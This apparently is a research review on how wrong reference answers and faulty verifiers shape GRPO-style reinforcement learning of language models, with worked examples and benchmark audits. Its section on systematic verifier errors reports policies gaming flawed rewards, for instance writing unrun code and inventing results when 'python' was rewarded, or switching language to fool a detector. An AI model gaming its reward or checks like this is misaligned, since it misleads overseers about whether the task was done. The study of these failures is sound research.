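| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Off | On |
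| Wrong reference | Model's most common answer, when wrong | Most frequent wrong answer, on questions the model sometimes solves |
| Check that it is wrong | GPT-5 and hand inspection | Automatic verifier |
| Score | Accuracy on mathematics competitions | Average of 16 attempts on mathematics and science tests |

At low error rates, the results hardly conflict, since a loss of 1.5 points would still look close to clean on a training curve. Several differences also favor tolerance in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, including its milder wrong references, the penalty, and the likelihood that some references counted as wrong were right. Their 15 passes should have reduced tolerance, since the model was trained on each wrong reference many more times.

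The starting point for measuring gains matters more. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, a model rewarded only for boxing an answer achieved much of the apparent gain. Clean references added roughly 3 to 10 points beyond that, depending on the test. If the 1.5-point loss is real, it is about one seventh to one half of what the references contributed. The same loss looks negligible next to the total gain over an untrained model with a badly suited prompt.

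The results for Qwen in mathematics with 50% to 70% of references wrong remain unreconciled. Rahman and colleagues report that the gains survive, which is compatible with a loss of several points against clean training. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points at 50%. Neither group trained on the other's wrong references. Comparing a run at 70% with a coin-toss run under the same settings would show whether Qwen learned anything from the remaining correct references or made only the gains that need no references.

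The database-query results are harder to explain. All five models in that experiment lost accuracy, and the smallest had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest model Rahman and colleagues used, so size alone evidently does not make a model tolerant of errors. Like graph puzzles, database queries may be less familiar from pretraining, but nobody has tested that explanation by giving a model more database text before training it on the faulty pairs.

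## Whether the errors are random or systematic

Most of the experiments that found training tolerant of errors reversed rewards at random. Cai and colleagues, like Rad and colleagues, model a verifier as corrupting rewards at two fixed rates, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. Zhu and Kang object that real verifiers are usually deterministic programs and that wrong annotations depend on the question. The objection is sound, because a wrong reference stays wrong every time its question comes up, but persistence alone does not explain the dispute. If Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for the same questions throughout training, those errors were as persistent as wrong references, and the Qwen model still kept most of its gain. Rule-based verifiers also tend to fail on several rollouts of the same question at once. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between such failures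 in groups of eight, where 0 would mean that they were independent, although this may be because some questions are harder to grade. The effect of a persistent error depends on how it changes training on its own question and on how much that question influences the others.

### J for a single question

Youden's index J, which determines the direction of learning in Rad and colleagues' equation, can be calculated separately for each question. The table gives J for the eight cube rollouts, of which five ended in 12, two in 10 and one in 7.

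| Stored reference | Correct answers rewarded | Incorrect answers rewarded | J | Advantage gap, correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 | +2.07 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | −0.67 | −1.54 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 | −1.01 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

No wrong reference gives a positive J, so more training alone cannot improve the policy on the question. With 10 or 7 as the reference, more training makes the policy worse.

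The negative values also understate the problem, because J falls further during training. A verifier with 10 as its reference identifies that answer perfectly, so GRPO raises the probability of 10 just as it would if 10 were correct. If all the other answers are treated as one, Rad and colleagues' equation for clean rewards implies that the policy needs about 1.8 times as long to go from giving 10 in two of eight rollouts to giving it 90% of the time as it would need, with the right reference, to go from giving 12 in five of eight to 90%. The difference comes only from the lower starting point. Once the policy gives 10 in 90% of rollouts, nearly all the incorrect answers are 10, so the false positive rate is close to 100% and J is close to −1.

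Rad and colleagues' equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, even if the error rates change during training. But their experiment kept the rates fixed, so it could not show how changing rates affect learning.

### J averaged over a dataset

Suppose that 20% of a dataset's references are wrong and that each rewards 30% of the incorrect answers to its question. J is 1 for the sound questions and −0.3 for the others, so the average is

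0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.74

Reversing each reward with a probability of 13% gives the same average J as the wrong references, 0.74, but the two datasets don't train equally good models. With random reversals, every question has a J of 0.74, so the model improves on all of them and needs only somewhat more time than with clean data. With wrong references, it improves at full speed on four fifths of the questions and gets worse on the rest.

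How these effects combine depends on whether an update on one question changes the answers to others. If updates never carried over, the policy would eventually answer correctly wherever the reference answer was correct and reproduce the reference errors elsewhere. It would be right on 80% of the training questions while earning nearly the full reward. If updates carried over completely, the questions would behave like one large question with a J of about 0.74. Real training lies between these cases, and Lv and colleagues' result suggests that, for Qwen in mathematics, a good deal carries over. A test on new questions measures only what carries over, which is one reason test scores can hold up while the policy learns wrong answers to particular training questions.

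Yang and colleagues' formula for the tolerable error rate leads to the same conclusion. In the case worked out earlier, where updates carry over at a quarter of their strength, the limit is one fifth, so the example dataset would be right at the limit despite an average J of 0.74. Their analysis predicts that above the limit, the wrong answers eventually dominate on the affected questions.

Yang and colleagues also extend the formula to training with the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. In their version, the penalty lowers the tolerable error rate whenever the starting model prefers the correct answer. This looks mistaken, because the penalty is zero at the start and afterwards opposes movement in either direction, so it should also resist a drift toward the wrong reference. Rad and colleagues' finding that the penalty can prevent total collapse is more consistent with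 this reasoning.

The training reward does not reveal the problem. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the model earned an average reward 149% higher with wrong references than with clean ones, because the wrong references were its own most common wrong answers. The entropy of its word choices, a measure of their variety, fell by 9%. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless class these references among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. That is reasonable across the dataset, since no single trick earns the reward on every question, but on each question the policy exploits the error by repeating its usual mistake.

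### Active and inactive wrong references

Yang and colleagues define a wrong reference as inactive only if the policy has no chance of producing it. Taken literally, this leaves almost nothing inactive, because a model that samples its words gives nearly any short answer a tiny probability. In practice, a wrong reference is inactive if it doesn't appear among the rollouts. A reference can change category as the policy learns or abandons a mistake.

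To make inactive references, Yang and colleagues replaced correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Active references, which the model does produce, were harder to choose in advance. Even if the model gave each of 400 wrong reference answers half of the time, the chance that all 400 would appear at least once in eight rollouts per question would be only 21%. They therefore took the active references from the incorrect answers that the model produced during training.

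Their active references are harsher than ordinary ones in one respect, because the policy always has an answer that matches. They may be milder in another, because a reference taken from the latest rollouts can change between passes, unlike a stored mistake, so the policy may not be pushed in the same direction each time.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO on 800 mathematics questions. The first two columns of scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The last two are averages over three tests of science and general academic knowledge, which the training in this experiment did not cover.

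| Wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.8% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Active references did more damage at every rate, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. On the mathematics tests, the difference between the two kinds of reference was less than two points from 30% to 70%. In the other subjects, it grew from about four points at the lowest rate to eight at 50% and 70%. Yang and colleagues did not include a run with no wrong references, so the table cannot show how much damage the first 10% did.

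Inactive references also lowered accuracy, by 8.4 points in mathematics as their share rose from 10% to 50%. The number of usable questions fell from 720 to 400 over that range, but the loss does not seem to follow this number closely, since the score then stayed flat until only 80 usable questions remained. A run on 4,000 questions with half of the references inactive also suggests this. It had 2,000 usable questions, nearly three times as many as the 10% run on 800, but scored 40.5%, four points lower.

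The penalty might contribute to this loss. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the rewards don't change the policy, but the penalty still pulls it back toward its starting point. The penalty's weight was small, so this effect may have been small too. Chance might also contribute. About three fifths of the fall between 10% and 30% comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 questions each. The 10% run scored above 20% on both, while no other run in the table with inactive references scored above 13% on either. Repeated runs would show whether the 10% result was unusually good.

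The difference between inactive and active references was greater for larger models. With half of the references wrong, Qwen3-8B's mathematics score rose from 29.5% to 46.8% with inactive references and 40.5% with active ones. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 34.8% to 44.2% and 38.1%, respectively. The gap was about six points for both models, compared with 0.6 for the smaller Qwen model.

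These results seem to conflict with Zhu and Kang's run on random integers. Such references should usually be inactive, but they did more harm than the model's own wrong answers. Chance matches may explain that collapse. Yang and colleagues used strings that were less likely to match, and at least a tenth of their questions had sound references. The two experiments therefore tested different things, though both used references the model would seldom produce.

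### Systematic verifier errors

A verifier can also make the same kind of mistake on every question. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always calculate the right answer. They added one chosen fault to a correct verifier and tracked both the faulty reward and the true one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. The policy saw each question only once, so any effect of the fault had to carry over from one question to others.

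They distinguish three harmful outcomes. Training is delayed if the true reward lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches about the same level. Training plateaus if the true reward rises but settles at a lower level, and collapses if the true reward falls. The table shows how many of 500 new sums each trained model solved on a single attempt.

| Verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
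|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
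| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Wrong rejections were mostly harmless because the policy could avoid them by no longer using the formula marker, after which it learned from accurate rewards. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that caused the language-detection program to misidentify their language. With random rejections, however, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run when training stopped, so calling that effect a delay understates it.

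Wrong acceptances were worse. When the verifier accepted approximate sums, it was accepting almost every incorrect answer by about step 50. The rollouts in a group then usually all earned the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish exact answers from close ones and the policy stopped improving.

The two words had different effects because the policy learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code, did not run it, and made up the result. In one example it gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

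Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate every rollout's advantage using the true reward, then average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. In the cube example, if a word appeared in both rollouts that ended in 10 and in one that ended in 12, its conditional advantage would be (−1.29 − 1.29 + 0.77) / 3 = −0.60, so rewarding that word would favour bad reasoning.

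They tested this on dozens of three-token phrases, training a separate model for each. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and initially appeared in 12.8% of outputs. Rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt without answering, and the true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but initially appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. That model stopped using the phrase, and its true reward reached 0.89, about the same as with a clean verifier. Rewarding phrases associated with correct answers, such as "to the result", produced plateaus.

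A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicts these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate sums that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, so its J was higher, but the models, especially OLMo, performed worse after training than with the full range. Unlike a symmetrical tolerance, which favours neither direction, a one-sided tolerance seems to teach the policy to overshoot or undershoot.

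These patterns held for three random seeds and for a model with 32 billion parameters. The choice of starting model mattered more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, so that fault did no harm. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the model collapsed at every tolerance except one part in ten thousand, where it plateaued. One of the verifiers in Xin's audit uses that tolerance.

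The untrained models' low scores also make training look more beneficial than it was. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the sums, but 53.3% when its word choices were less random. Clean training may therefore have helped largely by making the model more consistent, and the plateaus at 64% to 69% are less impressive than they look.

### Errors that occur only some of the time

Real faults do not always recur so reliably. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with a verifier that wrongly accepted the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time. The plateaus became milder as the rate fell. With "python" at 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps but did not reach the clean score. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word and its progress was close to normal.

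The policy recovered at 80% because, once it could solve the sums, a correct answer always earned the reward, while a made-up one containing "python" earned it four times in five. At 100%, both earn the same reward and the made-up answer is easier. This does not explain the result at 50%, because an honest attempt initially succeeded only about 20% of the time, so made-up answers containing "python" should have earned more at first. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that measure uses the true reward and does not depend on how often the fault occurs. More likely, the policy learned to solve the sums before the word had become common, and honest answers then earned more.

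### What carries over to wrong references

These experiments tested verifier errors, so they apply only partly to wrong references. The faults Egashira and colleagues studied depend on the text of the answer, whereas the errors caused by a wrong reference depend on the question. Their faulty verifiers also still rewarded correct answers, except in the runs with wrong rejections. With a wrong reference, every correct answer to the question is rejected, however the policy phrases it.

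Wrong references that affect only isolated questions do not give the policy a trigger like "python". The policy can learn the stored answer if it sees the question repeatedly, but no single habit earns reward across the dataset. If an entire topic has inactive wrong references, the effect should resemble that of a verifier that rejects every answer in that topic. Egashira and colleagues expect training to plateau at best in that case, because the policy gets no useful signal.

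A mistake that recurs across many references is more like an intermittent verifier fault, but the policy has less room to recover. Suppose that a share s of the references on a topic contain the same mistake and that the policy cannot tell which ones. Repeating the mistake earns the reward with probability s, and answering correctly earns it with probability 1 − s, so the mistake earns more reward on average once s exceeds 50%. By contrast, a correct answer still earned more than the "python" trick when the verifier accepted that trick 80% of the time. A dataset with only 20% wrong references overall could pass the 50% threshold on one topic if its errors were concentrated there and repeated the same mistake.

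## Whether policies learn to reproduce annotators' mistakes

When many references on a topic contain the same mistake, repeating the mistake can earn more than answering correctly. A mistake that occurs only once offers no such gain, except on its own question. Both results follow from what the reward measures. If the verifier compares answers perfectly, a rollout that ends in answer a earns 1 when the reference is a and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore the probability that the reference is a, given the question. If a policy π gives answer a to question x with probability π(a | x), its average reward is

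E[reward | x] = Σ_a π(a | x) × P(reference = a | x)

The sum is a weighted average of the probabilities on the right, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The best policy therefore always gives the most likely reference answer, whether or not it is true. It reproduces a mistake only on questions where the mistake is a more likely reference than the true answer.

If 60% of the references for some kind of question give one answer and 40% give another, a policy trained by imitation does best by giving the two answers in those proportions, while a policy trained on rewards does best by always giving the first.

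### An isolated slip

Suppose 20 of 1,000 references contain unrelated slips, such as a miscounted edge or a dropped minus sign. On a new question of the same kind, the reference has a 98% chance of being correct, and the other 2% is spread over many different mistakes. Always answering correctly therefore gives the highest expected reward, 98% of the maximum. Because the slips have nothing in common, the policy can't learn anything from them that applies to a new question.

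The policy can still memorize the 20 wrong answers, which would add two points to its average reward on the training questions. To memorize one, it has to see the question more than once, and at least one rollout has to produce the wrong answer. If the policy gives that answer in 1% of its rollouts, and each pass includes eight rollouts per question, the chance of at least one match over 12 passes is 62%. The policy can therefore learn isolated mistakes during long training on a small dataset, but it is unlikely to learn them in a single pass.

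By the same argument, the policy can learn the truth even if most references are wrong. If 40% of references are true and six unrelated mistakes account for 10% each, a reference is still four times as likely to give the truth as any one mistake. GRPO gives extra weight to rare matches, but not enough to reverse this. If six of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and the other two each make a different one of these mistakes, the average advantage is +0.16 for each correct rollout and −0.47 for each incorrect one.

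### A shared convention

A person who reads from page 20 through page 50 reads 31 pages, but subtraction gives 30. Suppose annotators subtract on 70% of such questions, and nothing in the wording shows which ones. A policy that always answers correctly then earns the reward on 30% of them, while one that always subtracts earns it on 70%.

GRPO pushes the policy in the same direction. In a group split evenly between 30 and 31, the rollouts that match the reference get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Over many such questions, the average advantage is +0.4 for 30 and −0.4 for 31. Youden's index for this type of question is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so Rad and colleagues' equation also predicts that the policy will learn to subtract. It will also subtract on new questions, because it has learned a method rather than a list of answers.

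Such a convention can be hard to find in an audit. If 50 of 1,000 questions are of this type, the 35 wrong references add only 3.5 percentage points to the dataset's error rate. Gupta and Joshi call a wrong acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. By that definition, subtracting the page numbers is exploitable even though the dataset looks fairly clean.

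The outcome also depends on whether the question predicts which annotator answered it. Suppose one annotator in ten always subtracts and the questions go to annotators at random. About 10% of these references are then wrong, and the policy does best by counting correctly. But if that annotator answered all the questions from one textbook, and those questions have a recognizable style, the policy does best by subtracting on them and counting correctly on the rest.

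*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical method for studying human labeling and separates errors caused by ambiguous items, an annotator's systematic tendencies and unstable factors within a person. These sources correspond roughly to ambiguity, shared conventions and isolated slips. However, an annotator's tendency matters for a policy only if it affects the most likely reference answer to questions the policy can recognize.

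### Two defensible answers

Suppose 60% of annotators interpret a company's "best customers" as those who spent the most, and 40% as those who ordered most often. A policy that always gives the first answer is rewarded 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as the annotators do is rewarded 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training therefore moves the policy toward the first answer. Once all eight rollouts give that answer, their rewards are equal and training no longer changes the policy on that question. The policy stops giving the second answer even though none of the references was wrong, so correcting errors in the data would not prevent this.

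*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of disagreement in requests for recommendations on Reddit. In the main dataset, about five people replied to each request on average, and 88% of the suggested titles were named by only one person. The usual GRPO method takes one reply at a time as the reference. Li and colleagues show that a title's expected reward is then the share of repliers who named it, as in the formula above. They call the disagreement "legitimate variation, not annotation error".

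In their experiment, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons between eight recommendation lists, all eight got the same reward. They then rewarded any title that anyone had suggested, which reduced that share to 12%. Models trained this way needed 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the score that the usual method reached after 2,000 steps. When both methods ran until neither improved, the new one never scored significantly lower, but its lead often nearly disappeared. Disagreement had therefore mostly slowed training.

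A list of 20 titles can reflect several people's tastes, but a boxed answer can usually match only one person's judgment. Disagreement over a single answer can therefore slow training and also eliminate a defensible alternative. Accepting every annotator's answer would protect the alternative, but it would also reward one annotator's mistake as much as an answer everyone gave.

### Memorizing an answer or repeating a mistake

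The next table separates what a policy does best on new questions from what it could gain by memorizing the training questions.

| Case | Best answer on a new question | Average reward for it | What memorizing training questions adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slips, 2% of references | The truth | 98% | The stored mistakes |
| Shared convention, 70% of references | The mistake | 70% | The truth, where the reference is sound |
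| Two defensible answers, 60% and 40% | The more common answer | 60% | The less common answer, where it is the reference |

A policy trained on wrong reference answers may memorize them, which need not affect its answers to other questions, or learn the mistaken method behind them, which will produce errors wherever it applies. Both raise the training reward, so researchers have to test the policy on new questions to tell them apart, checking whether it gives the particular wrong answers that the annotators' mistake would produce. A lower test score isn't enough to show that the policy learned the mistaken method, because the policy could have just learned less.

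### Evidence that policies fit wrong references

The 149% higher reward that Zhu and Kang measured on wrong references is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Those references were the untrained model's own most common answers, so some gap of this kind must have existed before training. As a hypothetical example, if the model initially gave the wrong reference in 40% of rollouts and the correct answer in 16%, the reward for matching the wrong one would already be 150% higher.

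The faster fall in entropy is better evidence because both runs started from the same model. Zhu and Kang interpret it as the model becoming overconfident and exploring less. But entropy also falls when a policy becomes confident for good reasons, so we can't conclude from entropy alone that the policy learned mistakes.

When the model had several attempts at a new test question, the version trained on wrong references did worse than one rewarded only for boxing an answer, whether or not it was correct. The harm from wrong references therefore extended beyond the training questions. It could have come from the model repeating mistakes it had learned or from a general loss of variety in its answers. Zhu and Kang do not compare the errors on test questions with the ones that training had rewarded.

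The clearest sign that a model can fit wrong references comes from Rahman and colleagues. For most of their models, corrupting more of the 2,048 references lowered the training reward throughout the run. But Llama's reward curves in mathematics were nearly identical at every level of corruption, which they take as evidence that it fits wrong answers more easily.

Their selection of questions supports this reading. They aimed for an even spread of difficulty, so the untrained model should have answered correctly about half of the time on average, with the other half split among all its wrong answers. No single wrong answer could start with a higher average rate than the correct one, and most would start much lower. To produce similar reward curves, Llama had to gain more on the questions with wrong references.

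Llama also seems to have memorized correct references. When its reward leveled off in the run on eight problems, its MATH-500 score had risen by only 10.8 points, about a third of the mathematics-trained Qwen model's gain.

A policy can change its final answer while keeping the correct reasoning. Rahman and colleagues also trained models without references, rewarding whichever answer was most common among 16 attempts. After 846 steps, a Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then wrote 0 in the answer box. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem, and because every attempt agreed, it earned the full reward. A policy that memorizes a wrong stored answer might likewise change only its last line, which could do little harm to its reasoning on other questions.

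### Early gains on wrongly labeled questions

Yang and colleagues offer the best evidence that policies can resist wrong references. In the run where they replaced half of the references with active wrong ones, the share of questions on which the policy's most common answer was correct rose above 60% early in training, both for questions with sound references and for those with wrong ones.

A policy that reproduced every stored reference would have scored zero on the second group. The reward on those questions never favored the correct answer, so the improvement must have come from training on the other questions. The policy seems to have first learned methods that work across questions, then begun to fit individual wrong references as accuracy on the second group fell behind. Human errors may be easier to fit because they stay the same between passes, while the active references in this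 run could change.

Yang and colleagues explain the early phase with a theorem about the log-ratio

L = log(P(correct answer) / P(stored wrong answer))

A policy that gives the correct answer twice as often as the wrong one starts at L = log 2 = 0.69, and odds of ten to one correspond to L = 2.30. If the correct answer starts out more likely and the share of wrong references is below the limit given earlier, L grows at least linearly with the number of steps. The rate is set by the drift minus an error that shrinks with more rollouts per question.

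The proof covers only the early phase, with small updates, so it does not predict when the wrongly labeled questions will fall behind. Its drift formula, γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n, multiplies the effect of sound references by γ because only part of an update carries over to other questions, but it counts the effect of wrong references in full. This suits wrong references that follow a shared convention, because they push the policy in the same direction. It is probably too pessimistic for isolated slips, because a slip on one question hardly makes a different slip more likely on another.

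Ordinary supervised training is more prone to memorizing labels than GRPO because each label affects the model whether or not the model would have produced it. *AQuA* (2023), which presents a tool for finding label errors, notes that large neural networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. Under GRPO, a policy would have to sample each of those labels before it could learn it.

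### Students that copy their supervisors

Before researchers trained policies on wrong references, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a similar question in supervised training, using labels from smaller language models to train larger ones. The researchers were surprised that the largest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the smaller students did.

They also tested artificial errors in a simpler setting, training only a linear classifier on a model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. In another, the mistakes were random, and a third mixed the two. They concluded that the structure of the mistakes played a major role in what the student learned, in addition to label accuracy. This fits the difference between a convention and isolated slips, because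 a student can imitate a rule but can't predict random errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines when a student model improves on its supervisor. It gives the example of a model with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. The study focuses on the student's complementary knowledge, meaning what it knows and the supervisor does not. It tests whether the similarity between the two models before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The same idea could apply to human annotators. A policy whose pretraining text contains the annotators' misconceptions may be less able to correct their mistakes and more likely to match them during training.

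In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), the student agreed with the supervisor on 90% of items at the smallest model size and 87% at the largest. Adding a training term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers reduced agreement. The study treats the high agreement as a sign that students may copy errors, but overall agreement also includes items the supervisor labeled correctly.

If the supervisor's accuracy is known, the figures still give a minimum for how many of its mistakes the student copied. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30 of 100 items and the student agrees with it on 90. Even if all ten disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes, the student has copied 20 of the 30. If they agree on 87 items, the minimum is 17.

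The mistakes tested in these studies came from models rather than people, and the students learned by imitation. Researchers can use the studies to decide what to measure, but they don't show whether policies repeat human mistakes under RLVR.

### A direct test with human errors

No published experiment seems to test directly whether RLVR teaches a policy to repeat annotators' mistakes on new questions. In the nearest controlled experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, policies learned to exploit a faulty verifier and also did so on new sums, but the researchers had designed the verifier's faults.

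Human annotators made the errors in BIRD, the database-query dataset, but Zhu and Kang measured only how often the models answered correctly. Their results therefore can't show whether the models learned to copy the annotators' mistakes or just learned nothing useful from the questions with wrong reference answers.

As a first test, which would need little new data, Zhu and Kang could score their trained models against both the original and corrected versions of the 161 test questions that Arcwise changed. If training on the original references makes a model reproduce the old, faulty results more often on these questions, the model has probably learned habits from the annotators.

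The comparison would have to leave out cases where Arcwise changed the question and cases where the faulty query happens to return the right result. Even with all 161 questions, it could detect only fairly large effects. A rise in the share of copied mistakes from 10% to 20% would amount to about 16 questions, with a standard error of about four percentage points. A rise of three points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

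A fuller experiment would sort the human errors by type and control how common each type is. For example, if annotators miscount duplicate customers in 70% of the relevant training questions, researchers could correct some of those references at random to create versions with error rates of 50% and 30%. They would then train the same starting model on each version, on fully corrected references, and on a version without the questions whose references were wrong.

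Every trained policy would then answer the training questions and new questions of the same type. For each question, the researchers would record the correct answer and the answer that the annotators' mistake would produce. They would also test the untrained model, since it may already make the same mistake.

If policies learn the most likely reference, the mistake should become more common on new questions when 70% of the references contain it, and less common when 30% do. On the training questions, policies could memorize mistakes at either level, and should memorize more of them with more passes. If the mistake spread equally to new questions at 30% and 70%, the argument that policies learn the most likely reference would be wrong or would leave out something important about how GRPO learns.

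## How the share of wrong references can be estimated

Such an experiment would require knowing how many references of each type are wrong. Developers would also need to know this to decide whether a dataset is worth correcting. Experts can't recheck a million answers, so every estimate extrapolates, either from a sample that people have checked or from a signal that is easier to collect, such as a strong model's disagreement with the reference. The main difficulty with these easier signals is telling wrong references apart from hard questions, because the signals respond to both.

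### Rechecking a random sample

If experts recheck n references drawn at random and find k wrong, the estimated share is p̂ = k/n, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 BIRD pairs, which puts the share of wrong references at 62%, plus or minus 3.9 points. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 600 items would give almost the same precision for a million pairs as for ten thousand. A useful estimate of a low rate needs a larger sample, about 1,800 items to measure a 5% rate to within one point. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, since 8 errors in it are compatible with any share from about 19% to 64%.

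The formula fails when the experts find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The usual remedy is to find the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. If a share p of the items is wrong, the probability that 100 random draws are all correct is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, so a clean sample of 100 gives an upper bound of about 3%. For a clean sample of n items, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 items with no errors.

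These margins cover only the luck of the draw. They assume that the experts judge every item correctly. Suppose instead that they miss a share m of the wrong references and object to a share f of the sound ones. The rate they report will on average be

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

The denominator is Youden's index for the experts. If 2% of the references are wrong, and the experts miss a fifth of those and object to 5% of the correct ones, they will report 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. But if the same experts reported 62%, the true rate would be 76%. Audit mistakes tend to make low error rates look higher and high ones look lower. A developer can estimate the miss rate m by planting corrupted references in the sample, although planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones.

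### Auditing what models fail

Careful reviewers can miss many errors, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for testing models. Each problem is based on a reported issue in an open-source Python project. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports at least 82 flawed problems among the 500 selected.

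Most of the flaws are in the tests, which serve as the references here. Each project's maintainers wrote the tests for their own fix, and a test that rejects a different working solution does the same harm as a wrong reference. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every objection. The reviewers found 59.4% of the 138 flawed. In 49 problems, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function named get_annotation that the problem never mentions. In another 26, they checked for features that the description left out. One of these came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

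The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. Dividing the 82 flawed problems by all 500 gives 16.4%, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. If 5% of the other 362 were also flawed, the overall share would be about 20%.

An audit of failures also tends to miss certain kinds of error. If a test accepts broken solutions, models pass it, and the problem never reaches the auditors. The same happens if a model saw the stored solution during pretraining. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An audit of GPT-5.2's failures would have missed that task.

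OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Coding agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

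Both percentages are calculated as if the other 445 tasks were sound. That assumption is more reasonable here than for SWE-bench Verified, because the filter covered the tests as well as the failures, but OpenAI does not report a hand check of unflagged tasks. Even if a check of 100 unflagged tasks had found none broken, there could still have been about 13 more broken tasks among the 445.

In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor reports auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Much of the gap between this range and OpenAI's 30% arises because OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which make a task too easy rather than impossible. These were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Without these tasks, the engineers' figure falls to 24.7% and the agents'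 to 23.3%, both close to the top of the contributor's range. The two figures are then only 1.4 points apart, so most of the disagreement between the engineers and the agents was about tests that were too lenient.

### Disagreement with a strong model

Developers of training data can rarely afford five engineers per item, so many of them compare the reference with a strong model's answer. Rastogi and colleagues did this in stages. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote one solution to each question, and a second model judged whether the final answer matched the reference. About 80% matched. GPT-OSS-120B then tried the remaining questions four more times, which confirmed another 8% of the dataset, and tried those still unmatched sixteen more times, which confirmed another 4%. At every stage, one matching answer was enough to count a reference as confirmed.

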